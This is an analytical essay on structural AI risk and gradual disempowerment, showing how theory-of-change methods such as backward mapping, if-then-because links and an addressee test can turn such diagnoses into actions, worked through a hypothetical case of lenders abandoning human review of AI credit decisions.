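# Theories of change for structural AI risk: from diagnosis to actors and actions

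## Structural AI risk and theories of change: the background

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm that comes from how AI changes incentives, competition and institutions. Such harm can occur even when every system works as designed and nobody has bad intentions. A typical case is a firm that hands decisions to AI because its rivals have done so and it would otherwise lose business to them. A theory of change is an explicit account of how people expect an activity to lead, step by step, to a result, with the assumptions behind each step. Charities, foundations and aid agencies use theories of change to plan their programmes and to check afterwards whether the programmes worked. The two subjects developed separately. Theories of change are relevant to structural risk because researchers on structural risk have explained in some detail what might go wrong, but have said much less about who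 should do what about it.

### Structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) contrasted structural risk with the two kinds of risk that dominated AI policy at the time. In misuse, someone uses AI to do harm, for instance by faking a recording to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, the bad user or the faulty machine. Remedies then tend to target that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits.

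Their example of what this misses is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent account, the European railways helped to cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but they changed what even a cautious government had to do to feel safe. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example is more an illustration than evidence.

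The three categories differ in whether the danger would go away if one person behaved differently. The harm probably wouldn't happen if the malicious user were denied access, and the car would brake if the engineer were more careful. In the structural case, the level of risk would stay roughly the same because everyone else would still face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

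AI can change the situation people are in. If it helped one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to strike back and might escalate first in a crisis, even if neither side ever used an AI weapon. The situation can also change how people build AI. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

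The Uber case fits the definition less neatly than the railways do. An engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might well have saved a life, but would have done nothing about the pressure on the next team. So it seems more useful to ask what was structural about any incident than to classify only some incidents as structural. Most real cases probably involve some carelessness and some bad incentives, and a few also involve malice.

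The label also affects whom people blame. Commenting on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. That may be fair to a firm that only followed its rivals. But the culprit is usually the one who has to change, so a reader who finds no culprit may conclude that there is nobody to approach.

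People can have the power to reduce a risk even when nobody is to blame for it. Nobody is at fault for a steep slope, but the local council can still close the road below it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue similarly that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the pressures on AI firms, provided that regulators have the money and competence to do it. The problem is harder between countries, because no legitimate authority stands above them all.

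### Two diagnoses

A diagnosis here means a claim about what is going wrong and how, before anyone proposes a remedy. Two diagnoses from 2025 have much in common.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but mostly because these systems depend on people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Firms need workers, who also spend their wages as customers. If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and so does much of the pressure to look after people. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies that keep strict human oversight lose ground to companies that don't, and states face a similar choice in competition with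 other states.

Obvious remedies can also make matters worse. If a government taxes AI profits to pay its citizens an income, they come to rely on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call the whole process gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as these depend less on people. They think it could end in human extinction.

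Much of this is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has ever seen these systems run without relying on people. The nearest thing to a test is the rentier state, a country that lives off oil or minerals and has little need to tax its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues mention such states briefly, while *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses them as its central comparison.

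Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors, meaning large organisations such as states and corporations, care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason and may weaken the second. A government funded by AI companies would then have little more financial reason to pay for schools than one funded by oil. Economists call the poor record of many resource-rich countries the resource curse, and Drago and Laine name their diagnosis after it.

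The evidence from oil is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat from the 1970s on. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and it now has a national fund worth more than $300,000 per person.

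Drago and Laine attribute welfare spending in states like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt, and they expect AI to reduce that fear by helping states detect and defeat their opponents. They also consider Norway hard to copy. They may be right on both counts, but people in countries with similar incomes have lived very differently, which suggests that the incentive influences the outcome without determining it. Institutions and political pressure made a difference, and people can work on both. Drago and Laine also reject the idea that the bad path is inevitable.

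The diagnoses differ in whose decisions they emphasise. Drago and Laine focus on powerful organisations and what these stand to gain. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could happen just because individuals and institutions follow their local incentives. They listed broad kinds of response, but wrote in January 2025 that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

### Theories of change

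In the late 1980s and early 1990s, American foundations such as Ford, Pew and Annie E. Casey began funding comprehensive community initiatives. Each one tackled many of a poor neighbourhood's problems at once, from schools and health care to housing and jobs. Evaluators could measure outcomes such as school attendance or unemployment, but they could not tell from these figures what had worked or why, because so much was changing at once and there was no feasible way to assign whole communities to a programme at random.

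The sociologist Carol Weiss proposed a way round this in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, a 1995 paper for the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation. She argued that every social programme rests on a theory of how it will work, though often nobody has written it down. She recommended that evaluators set out the theory in as much detail as possible and then check which parts hold.

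Weiss's example was a job-training course for disadvantaged young people. Weiss broke the idea that teaching them skills will get them work into fifteen assumptions. For example, young people must hear about the course, sign up and keep attending. The trainers must teach well. Jobs with decent pay must exist in the trades the course covers, employers must hire the trainees, and the trainees must stay. Each of these can fail, and in practice many do, which helps to explain why even the best such programmes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. Policymakers hailed one in San Diego as a great success when about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had work after two years, and some of that gain later faded. Weiss thought the lesson applied well beyond social programmes, writing that "In a sense, all policy is theory," because a policy rests on the claim that if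 we do A, then B will follow.

The paper became a classic among evaluators, according to Sharon Rallis, a former president of the American Evaluation Association and a student of Weiss. *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives* (Connell and Kubisch, 1998) turned the proposal into a working approach and added three tests. A theory should be plausible, meaning that evidence and common sense support it. It should be doable with the money, people and political backing available. It should also be testable, meaning specific enough for an evaluator to track.

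Aid agencies also adopted the practice. Britain's Department for International Development began using it formally in 2010 and then commissioned *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* (Vogel, 2012), which drew on 40 interviews with staff at 25 organisations and found no single definition or set method. Some people used a theory of change to map the steps from inputs to results, while others used it to argue with colleagues about how change happens. It appealed partly because people were disappointed with the logframe, an older planning table that had often become a contractual formality. Vogel's interviewees expected theories of change to become a formality too if funders made them compulsory. Weiss had already noted in 1995 that evaluators had completed only a few large studies of this kind and that grand promises would be premature.

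Four terms recur in all of this work: activity, output, outcome and impact. INTRAC's *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2023), a guide from an organisation that supports civil society groups, explains them with a project for farmers. The activity is what the staff do, which is to drive seeds to the farms and run training sessions. The output is what this work delivers, in this case farmers who have seeds and know how to plant them. The outcome is the change that follows, when the farmers plant the seeds and eat or sell the harvest. The impact is the lasting difference to people's lives, such as a better standard of living for the farmers and their families.

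The distinction between outputs and outcomes matters most here. According to the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), outputs are within the control of the team that does the work. For example, a team can control how many sacks of seed it delivers, but the outcome, whether farmers plant the seed, is up to the farmers. If staff count only the sacks, they may find out too late that the seed was never planted.

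For a researcher, the study is the activity and the published paper is the output. Everything after that depends on other people. If an official reads the paper and changes a rule, that is an outcome. (From the official's side the new rule is an output. INTRAC is relaxed about such overlaps and cares more that the chain as a whole makes sense.)

### From a mechanism to an action

Competitive delegation is handing decisions to AI to avoid losing to rivals who do. In an invented example, the human review case, firms use AI to decide on job and loan applications, and at first a person checks each decision. Then one firm drops the check, which saves on salaries and lets it answer applicants faster. Its rivals do the same to keep up, and after a few years people check hardly any of the decisions.

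Even if researchers document all of this accurately, it is still unclear what anyone should do about it. A manager who reads the paper and rehires the reviewers will bear the cost alone, while applicants to every other firm will still face a machine whose decisions nobody checks. Recommending that "society should preserve human oversight" doesn't help either, because nobody is responsible for carrying it out.

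Getting from the mechanism to an action requires specifying an actor, a power, a motive and a date. The actor is a particular person or office, such as the head of supervision at a financial regulator. The power is something this official can do to change how others behave, such as imposing a rule on every lender at once, which would remove the advantage of dropping the check. The official also needs a motive, since lenders will object and the regulator has plenty of other work. There is usually a date, such as the close of a consultation, after which the same paper is of little use.

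In *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, a guide for the Aspen Institute, Anderson tells planners to predict exactly who or what will change, by how much and over what period, at every step. Writers on structural risk are seldom this precise. Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed what collective rules for AI would require: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them and the political means to punish those who cross them. They did not assign any of these large tasks to anyone. Drago and Laine propose guarding against AI catastrophes, spreading AI widely and making institutions more democratic, but when they introduce this programme, they say only that "we" should carry it out.

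None of this shows that the diagnoses are wrong. Connell and Kubisch saw a similar problem in neighbourhood programmes. People agreed easily on long-term goals, which were too broad to upset anyone, and they could usually name their first activities. The steps in between were the hardest to specify, partly because little was known about them and partly because they could mean moving money or power away from someone. When asked what they would be doing in year five, people commonly answered, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you." In the human review case, most people would accept the goal, and the first activity, writing the paper, is already done. The middle step, in which some official has to confront the lenders before the consultation closes, has not been specified.

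## Turning a diagnosis into a causal chain

Filling in the missing middle of the human review case takes six steps. The author restates the diagnosis as an observable mechanism, states the desired result, and works backward to what must be true before it. They then write each link in a fixed form, list the assumptions, and mark the links they can influence. Most people would rather start with what they already do, which for a researcher is writing papers, and this order helps prevent that.

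### Stating the mechanism and the result

"Competition is eroding human oversight" is a fair summary of the human review case, but nobody could check it or intervene in it without breaking it into events. A lender stops having people check its AI's decisions. Its cost per application falls, and it answers applicants in minutes instead of days. Borrowers leave slower lenders for it. Those lenders notice and cut their own reviewers in response. After a few years, most rejected applicants never have a person look at their case. These events all leave evidence, such as staffing figures, response times, market shares and the papers that managers put to their boards.

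Writing the diagnosis as a causal chain also shows what would prove it wrong. If lenders that had lost no customers cut their reviewers just as fast as lenders that had, they probably did it because reviewers are expensive or because the AI makes fewer mistakes, and competition had little to do with it. The choice of remedy depends on the cause, because a firm that cut its reviewers reluctantly might welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, whereas a firm that just wants to save money will fight one.

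The result has to be just as specific, as Anderson recommends for every step. In the human review case, with invented figures, the result might be that within five years, nine in ten people rejected by a large employer or lender can appeal to a person who changes the decision when they show it was wrong. This is a far smaller result than preventing gradual disempowerment, but people could tell whether it had happened.

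### Working backward

The next step is backward mapping, a term that goes back at least to Elmore's *Backward mapping* (1979), an article on how policies are implemented. *Theory of Change Technical Papers* (Taplin, Clark and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with "so-that" reasoning. Its example is an organisation that seeks more media coverage of children without health insurance, so that the public becomes more aware, so that policymakers take an interest, so that policies change, so that more children have insurance. Each step sounds reasonable, but the organisation started from what it had already decided to do.

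A researcher who reasoned like this about human review would publish a paper to get legislators' attention, so that they pass a law and applicants get a fair hearing. Working backward produces a longer list of steps. An applicant can't get a decision changed unless the reviewer can overrule the AI. To do that, the reviewer needs time, the file and permission from the firm, which is unlikely to provide them unless somebody checks. An inspector needs legal powers, a budget and a standard to check against, since without a standard a firm could satisfy the law by having someone click "approve" four hundred times an hour. All of these steps require a law first, and legislators need a reason to pass it.

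At each stage, Taplin and colleagues ask what the outcome requires and whether that would be enough. A law is probably necessary here but clearly not enough, and the researcher's shorter version hides this. Taplin and colleagues call such a gap a "missing middle".

### The seven links

*Practical Approaches to Theories of Change in Conflict, Security & Justice Programmes* (Woodrow and Oatley, 2013), a guide for Britain's Department for International Development, recommends writing a theory in the form "If we do X, then Y, because Z." For example, if a programme finds jobs for young former fighters, then violence between communities becomes less likely, because unemployed youths are the most likely to join the fighting and many still have weapons. For structural risk, it helps to replace "we" with a named actor, because the researcher will do very little of the work.

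Here is the human review case in that form. The links are invented for illustration and do not describe the history of any actual law.

1. If researchers publish a finding on how many hiring and credit decisions nobody checks, then legislators have grounds for a law, because the finding shows that competition stops firms from fixing the problem one by one.
2. If the legislature adopts a duty of human review that binds every firm, then a standards body can define what counts as review, because the law gives it the mandate.
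3. If the standards body writes standards for the time, information and authority a reviewer must have, then an inspector can tell a real review from a token one, because there is something to compare it with.
4. If the government appoints authorities with staff and the power to fine, then firms have a reason to comply, because cheating may now cost more than the reviewers' salaries.
5. If firms comply, then a person looks at each contested case, because someone at the firm now has that job.
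6. If reviewers really can overrule the AI, and do so when it is wrong, then applicants have a reason to ask for a review, because it might change the outcome.
7. If applicants use the review to correct mistakes and challenge bad reasons, then they keep real influence over decisions about their work and money, because firms can no longer treat the AI's answer as final.

The "because" is the hardest part to write and the easiest to leave out. Woodrow and Oatley's main worked example is a campaign for a law against sex discrimination in hiring and pay. Its planners brainstorm activities and results, keep only the results, and put them in order: women voice their concerns, women's groups mobilise, public opinion shifts, decision makers change their minds, and the law passes. Woodrow and Oatley then write an if-then statement for each of the first four results, but none includes a "because".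 One says that if campaigners approach male decision makers through their mothers, sisters, daughters and wives, the men will vote for the law. If they had had to give a reason, someone might have asked whether this was likely.

The example also stops when the law passes. Woodrow and Oatley acknowledge that a law may not reduce discrimination by itself, and mention that male legislators might go along with one because they expect it to be unenforceable. In the human review case, the legislature's vote is only the second of seven links in the chain.

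### Assumptions and influence

Taplin and colleagues distinguish assumptions about the whole route, about a particular link, and about the setting. In the human review chain, the assumption about the whole route is that legislation is the right approach, though pressure from investors or large customers might work faster. One assumption about a link, the one from authorities to compliance, is that fines will be big enough to matter. The assumptions about the setting are that firms can find enough competent reviewers and can't escape the duty by moving their decisions abroad. If such a condition isn't safely in place, Taplin and colleagues advise making it a step in the chain, so that someone has to bring it about.

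The weakest assumption is probably that human reviewers improve the decisions. The AI may well be more accurate than a tired person with forty files to get through. If so, a reviewer who often overrules it will make decisions worse on average. Human review can still improve decisions if applicants can tell the reviewer something the AI didn't know, for instance that a debt on their record belongs to someone with the same name. So the standards should probably require firms to let applicants add evidence. An author who had only written "human review makes decisions fairer" could easily have missed this requirement.

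Woodrow and Oatley also suggest asking who benefits from the present situation and how they might resist change. Firms that have already dismissed their reviewers would have to hire again, but they needn't oppose the law openly. They could ask for an exemption for small loans, send their own engineers to the committee that writes the standards, or assign ten thousand cases to one reviewer. Each tactic would weaken a different link in the chain, so the question is worth asking about each link.

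The last step is to mark what the author can influence. Taplin and colleagues draw a dashed line, called the accountability ceiling, across the diagram. The organisation is accountable for the outcomes below the line and only hopes to contribute to those above it. It can raise the line by finding partners, or lower it if too much is beyond its control. A team of three researchers could be accountable for publishing the finding, and perhaps for sending the standards body a draft it can use, but the team has no say over the inspectors' budget. It may also have more influence over the standards than over the vote that has to come first, so marking each link separately makes more sense here than drawing a single line.

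The links beyond the team's reach still belong in the chain, because somebody has to carry them out. If the team can't think of anyone who would, it is better to find out before spending two years on the paper. (How likely all seven links are to hold is a separate question.)

### A published example

Authors in AI governance sometimes publish such chains. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), a workshop paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that so many AI findings fail to hold up that policymakers can't tell which risks deserve attention. In the theory of change in its appendix, policymakers first require AI research, or at least research that informs policy, to meet better standards, which raises the share of reliable findings. People who work on AI governance then understand AI's capabilities and risks better and pass this understanding on to stakeholders,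 who push for effective policy.

Nearly all of the paper's argument concerns the step from standards to reliable findings. The proposed standards are larger samples, publication of negative results, and preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their predictions and planned experiments in advance. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams support these standards with replication results from other sciences. When psychologists repeated 100 published studies, only 36 percent of the repeats gave a significant result in the same direction as the original. A team that set out to repeat 193 cancer biology experiments completed 50, and found effects 85 percent smaller on average than the originals had reported.

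These figures show that fields with loose standards publish a lot of weak findings. They are weaker evidence that a mandate would help, and another of the paper's examples suggests that it might not. The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* required authors to share their data, but most ignored the requirement. A 2006 study found that only 68 of the 266 articles that should have had an entry in the journal's archive did, and that 14 of 62 empirical articles could be replicated. In the terms of the human review case, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams include the duty but leave out the authorities and the firms' compliance.

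Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams mostly assume the later links in the causal chain. Their closest evidence is their account of *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper in which the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff linked high public debt to slower growth. Governments that favoured austerity cited it, and other researchers later found missing data and errors in the calculations. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also report an argument that the eurozone used the paper to support a treaty limiting public debt to 60 percent of GDP, although that limit dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. At most, the episode shows that a faulty finding can reach governments that have a use for it. It doesn't show that a sound finding would have led to better policy, since ministers who wanted to cut spending could have looked for another argument.

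The chain is also somewhat circular. It begins with policymakers imposing a sensible mandate, but the diagnosis is that policymakers lack the information to make sensible policy. This may be solvable, because requiring preregistration takes less expertise than judging whether an AI model is dangerous. If that is the solution, the chain should include it. The final link has a similar gap. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams warn that companies could exploit the confusion to capture their regulators, but companies would still have their money and lobbyists if the research improved. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams still deserve credit for writing out the chain, because doing so makes these problems easy to find.

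### Whether the diagnosis is too loose to map

A causal chain can't be built on a diagnosis that is too vague, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives some reasons to worry that this one is. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for leaving out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička argues that in both scenarios feedback only makes things worse and society passively loses control. People have often fought back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so Jedlička expects AI to take several different paths rather than one steady decline.

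The same could be true of hiring and credit. Rejected applicants might organise, a newspaper might expose a lender, or a bank might attract customers by promising that a person reads every application. If something like this is likely, a chain starts from a false premise when it assumes that firms will keep dropping reviewers until a law stops them.

This objection seems stronger against the forecast than against the mapping. Jedlička mainly disputes the idea of a global and permanent loss of control. A causal chain for hiring and credit in one country needs only the local mechanism, which staffing and response-time records can help confirm or refute. Jedlička also grants that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The reviewers could easily disappear in that time.

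Mapping also supplies some of what Jedlička finds missing, because each link needs someone to act and asking who will resist brings conflict into the plan. Jedlička acknowledges that the paper offers no full procedure for building scenarios from its social mechanisms, and suggests that future work state more explicitly when each mechanism becomes decisive. An if-then-because statement that lists its assumptions does this on a small scale.

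However, the critique exposes a problem with the human review chain. Jedlička stresses that people act on their interpretation of a situation. Depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing, for example, can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Publishing the finding could have a similar effect, because a lender that still employs reviewers would learn that most of its rivals don't and might stop paying for them too. So the first link needs the further assumption that legislators will react to the paper faster than firms do.

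Some diagnoses are too vague to turn into a causal chain. Kulveit and colleagues worry that as AI produces more of our culture, the culture will evolve in ways that serve people less well. This may be right, but it is hard to express as a series of observable events. An author who can't name anything that would look different without the mechanism should probably work on measuring it before proposing a law.

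### Whether writing a theory of change helps

There isn't much evidence that writing a theory of change leads to better results. *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies* (2025) cites guidance from Britain's Medical Research Council that interventions with a stated theory of change are more likely to work and to last, because their designers consider the local context and the causal steps. That is a plausible argument rather than a measurement. *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions* (Breuer, Lee and colleagues, 2016) noted that little was known even about how widely public health programmes had used the approach. According to *Developing a theory of change* (2024), people use these theories more often to design an intervention than to test whether it works as they expected, which may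 help explain why the benefits are uncertain.

Agricultural scientists, like researchers on AI risk, depend on other people to act on their findings, so their experience with theories of change is a useful comparison. CGIAR, a global network of 15 agricultural research centres, has used theories of change in many of its programmes. According to a summary of programme reviews on EvalForward, an online forum for evaluators, the process got even scientists thinking about how change comes about, but there was limited evidence that anyone used the theories to measure results. The forestry programme adapted its targets every year and chose indicators that suited conditions in the field. The wheat programme never changed its theory, but reviewers still found it useful for setting priorities and for seeking and justifying funding.

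CGIAR later built a standard version into the planning of 32 large research initiatives. Belcher, Bonaiuti and Thiele (2024), in *Applying Theory of Change in research program planning*, reviewed the results and attributed the shortcomings partly to proposals rushed during the pandemic, but also to gaps in skill and disagreement about how research leads to change. They recommended training, better templates, an evaluation specialist on each design team, and more accountability for using the theory after the proposal was finished. In 2026, CGIAR staff were still trying to build a shared theory of change for Kenya. Boukaka, Kramer and Owuor (2026), in *From fragmented evidence to aligned impact*, write that CGIAR had plenty of evidence on what works there, but differences in indicators and study designs made the findings hard to connect.

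To study how theories of change are used day to day, Ho, van Wessel and Tamas interviewed 13 advocates and managers for *The Hidden Life of Theories of Change*. The interviewees came from a programme that the development organisation Hivos ran with partners in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Hivos's global office led the writing of a general theory of change, which national partners then adapted. Some partners found the general version incomprehensible or unworkable, and interviewees at all levels thought a good theory should be simple.

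The advocates rarely used the theory to decide what to do next. They watched for opportunities, such as a chance meeting or a sign of interest from an official, and consulted the theory mainly to check for a strong reason not to take them. Ho and colleagues compare it to a compass. The document left out much of what made the advocates effective, including their contacts, their sense of what works with a particular person, and their enthusiasm. Some of these omissions were deliberate. Several advocates said that "nobody wants to share their networks". Ho and colleagues worry that funders will assume the document covers everything that matters, and suggest treating it as a menu of options. Their study is small, one of them worked for Hivos, and they had no similar programme without a theory of change for comparison. But their account fits the agricultural experience, in which the thinking was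 often more useful than the finished document.

A team working on human review could use its seven links in much the same way, and revise them as it learns. Suppose a financial regulator unexpectedly invites comments on draft rules for loan decisions in the same week that the team is asked to give a conference talk on the future of work. The team would have good reason to spend the week on the regulator's draft, because clear standards are one of the links and the talk contributes to none of them. But the team couldn't learn from the chain which official is writing the rules, or what would persuade that official to change them.

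## Asking who would act on a finding

The team in the human review case now has seven links, and most of them depend on people it hasn't identified. It can look for these people with the addressee test, which consists of five questions about the addressee, the person or office that would have to act on a finding. Who is the addressee? Do they have the power to act? Do they have a reason to? Which of their decisions would change? By when would they need the finding? The test is a working practice rather than any one author's method, though several writers on research and policy have proposed parts of it.

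### The five questions

Suppose the team finds that most lenders in one EU country have stopped having people check AI decisions on loans, and that they stopped because their rivals had. Reading the law would give the team a more specific answer about who should act than "policymakers", which is what many researchers would say. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, according to the Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. For a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, the national authority is normally the country's financial supervisor. The team would therefore need to take its finding to that supervisor rather than to the AI Office, which is probably the best-known AI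 regulator in Europe.

The supervisor will gain a relevant power when the Act starts requiring firms that use AI for hiring or credit scoring to have trained people with real authority oversee it. The EU has postponed this requirement, along with the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Even then, as the Commission noted, enforcement will depend on whether each country gives its authorities enough resources.

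The supervisor's reasons are harder to judge from outside. A supervisor who handles complaints from rejected borrowers will probably care that nobody at the bank can correct an obvious mistake. They may care much less about the long-term loss of human influence over the economy, even if that is why the team did the research. The team can put the complaints first without changing the finding.

Imagining the opposite result helps show whether a decision would change. If the supervisor would write the same guidance whether lenders left 10 percent or 90 percent of their decisions unchecked, the percentage doesn't affect the guidance, and the team should find out what does. It may be how long a proper review takes.

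The date limits which studies are worth doing. Lenders would need several months to hire and train reviewers before December 2027, so the supervisor would have to publish guidance by about mid-2027 and would need the evidence before then. A team that starts at the end of 2026 has time for a small study but not a three-year one.

A finding that fails one question may still be useful to a different office or at a different time. The addressee also needn't be someone the team ever meets. (Outcome mapping, a planning method, has its own term, boundary partners, for the people a programme deals with directly.)

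### Four proposals put to the test

Kulveit and colleagues end *Gradual Disempowerment* with a list of possible responses in four groups: measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and working out how whole societies could stay aligned with human interests. The table takes four proposals from the list. The second column shows who should act, according to the paper, and the remaining columns are an attempt to fill in what the paper leaves out.

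| Proposal | Addressee in the paper | Best candidate | Power | Reason | Decision and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the AI share of GDP | None ("we") | A national statistics office | Can publish a trial estimate by itself | Weak until a finance ministry or central bank wants the figure | Whether to include it in the next work programme |
| Mandate human oversight of critical decisions | None, but a mandate implies a legislature | In the EU, national authorities and standards bodies | Enforcement starts in December 2027 | Complaints from applicants, against pressure from firms | What counts as oversight, by about mid-2027 |
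| Tax AI revenue progressively | None, but a tax implies a legislature | A finance ministry, which would draft the tax | Strong at home, weaker if firms can move profits abroad | Strong if income tax receipts fall | What to tax, in an annual budget |
| Develop "ecosystem alignment" | None | Research funders, at most | Can pay for research but can't put the result into effect | Depends on the funder | No decision or date |

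None of the four proposals names an office that would carry it out, though the mandate and the tax imply one, because only certain bodies can pass laws and raise taxes. This is only a mild criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, who set out to survey approaches and said they had no concrete plan. But anyone who takes an item from the list as a recommendation still has to work out who would act on it and how.

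Existing institutions could start on two of the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose. The first is AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. This share is hard to define because, for example, when a bank's software approves a loan, it is unclear how much of the interest the AI earned. Statisticians are unlikely to agree on an international answer soon, because the UN adopted the current manual for national accounts in 2025, 17 years after the previous one. But a single statistics office could publish a trial estimate without waiting for others. The second measurement is the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. For loans, a financial supervisor could ask lenders for the figure.

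The tax depends on the measurement, since a finance ministry can't tax AI revenue until it has defined it. The ministry's need for a figure could give the statistics office the reason it lacks to produce one. The team might therefore do better to approach the ministry first, even though the statistics office would do the measuring.

A measure may not work even when it is clear who should act on it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a limit on AI costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it, and that such limits will be much less effective if only some countries adopt them. They expect most of these measures to be stopgaps.

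"Ecosystem alignment" fails for a different reason. Kulveit and colleagues use the term for research that draws on fields such as ecology and institutional economics to study how to maintain human values and agency in complex systems of people and machines. A funder could decide to pay for this research, but nobody yet knows what actions its findings would support, so nobody can say who would act on them.

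### Designing a study for its user

A team can do more about the answers to the five questions if it chooses its topic with a user in mind than if it asks them only after finishing its paper. This needn't make the research shallow. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes argued that research can be both basic and applied, because whether researchers seek fundamental understanding is a separate question from whether they have a use in mind. Niels Bohr wanted to understand the atom and had no product in view. Thomas Edison wanted electric lighting that would sell. Louis Pasteur worked on practical problems such as spoiled wine and helped to found microbiology by doing so. Stokes called work like Pasteur's use-inspired basic research.

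The human review case contains a problem of this kind. Nobody can write a sensible standard for reviewers without some idea of how long a person needs to notice that the AI is wrong. The team could give loan officers files with planted errors, allow some officers thirty seconds per file and others ten minutes, and count the errors each group catches. Psychologists who study why people defer to machines would learn something from the result, and a standards committee could use it in a draft. Another survey showing that reviewers are disappearing would help the committee much less.

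People who find a topic useful may still distrust the answer. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) examined efforts to use science in environmental and agricultural policy, and concluded that information is more likely to have an effect when the people concerned see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it is relevant to what a decision maker needs, credible if it has adequate evidence and argument behind it, and legitimate if the people who produced it were fair to those with different interests and values.

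Efforts to improve one of these can damage another. If the supervisor helps choose the loan files, the experiment will be more salient, but lenders may suspect that the supervisor picked files to make them look bad. If lenders pay for it, consumer groups will suspect the opposite. The team could ask both sides to comment on the design before collecting data. That would help with legitimacy, but it might take months, which the supervisor may not have.

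To find possible users, a team could start with *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a long literature review that arranges the options in a sequence. Key actors are those whose decisions will significantly affect how advanced AI turns out, directly or by influencing other actors' decisions. Levers are the tools these actors can use. Pathways to influence are the ways other people can get key actors to use their levers well. In the human review case, a European standards body is an actor, a technical standard is its lever, and a seat on the drafting committee for one of the researchers is a pathway.

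The lists are most useful for finding actors a researcher might overlook. Besides legislatures and AI companies, they include judges, shareholders, trade unions and makers of chip equipment. Judges, for example, can extend existing law to AI in their rulings, and Maas suggests reaching them through legal scholarship and training courses. A team that had thought only of a new law might find that a test case over a wrongly refused loan would be faster.

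The sequence covers only part of the addressee test, because it helps identify who could act and with what power, but helps much less with whether they want to act or by when. Maas also defines a key decision partly by how hard it is to reverse. That would exclude a supervisor's guidance note, even though such a note could change what every lender does. The lists also go out of date quickly. The EU section includes the Commission, the Parliament and a proposed AI Board, but not the AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024. Maas expected the review to become outdated, and wrote that a list of options doesn't settle which actors to approach.

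Sometimes nobody can yet say who will use a finding. For such cases, Dafoe, who also wrote with Zwetsloot on structural risk, proposes the asset-decision model in *AI Governance* (2020). At some point, people such as chief executives, diplomats or heads of state will make important decisions, and research done now should produce assets that help them decide well. An asset can be a technical solution, an insight, a shared view of the risks, or a competent adviser whom the decision maker already trusts.

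Dafoe contrasts two views of where the value of research lies. On the product model, it lies in written answers to specific questions, which suits vaccine research because everyone knows what the product should do. On the field-building model, most of the value lies in the researchers themselves and the knowledge, contacts and authority they gain. Dafoe guessed, without a calculation, that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. Dafoe was building such a field at the time, which may have biased the guess upward, but notes that researchers are biased toward papers because grants and careers reward them.

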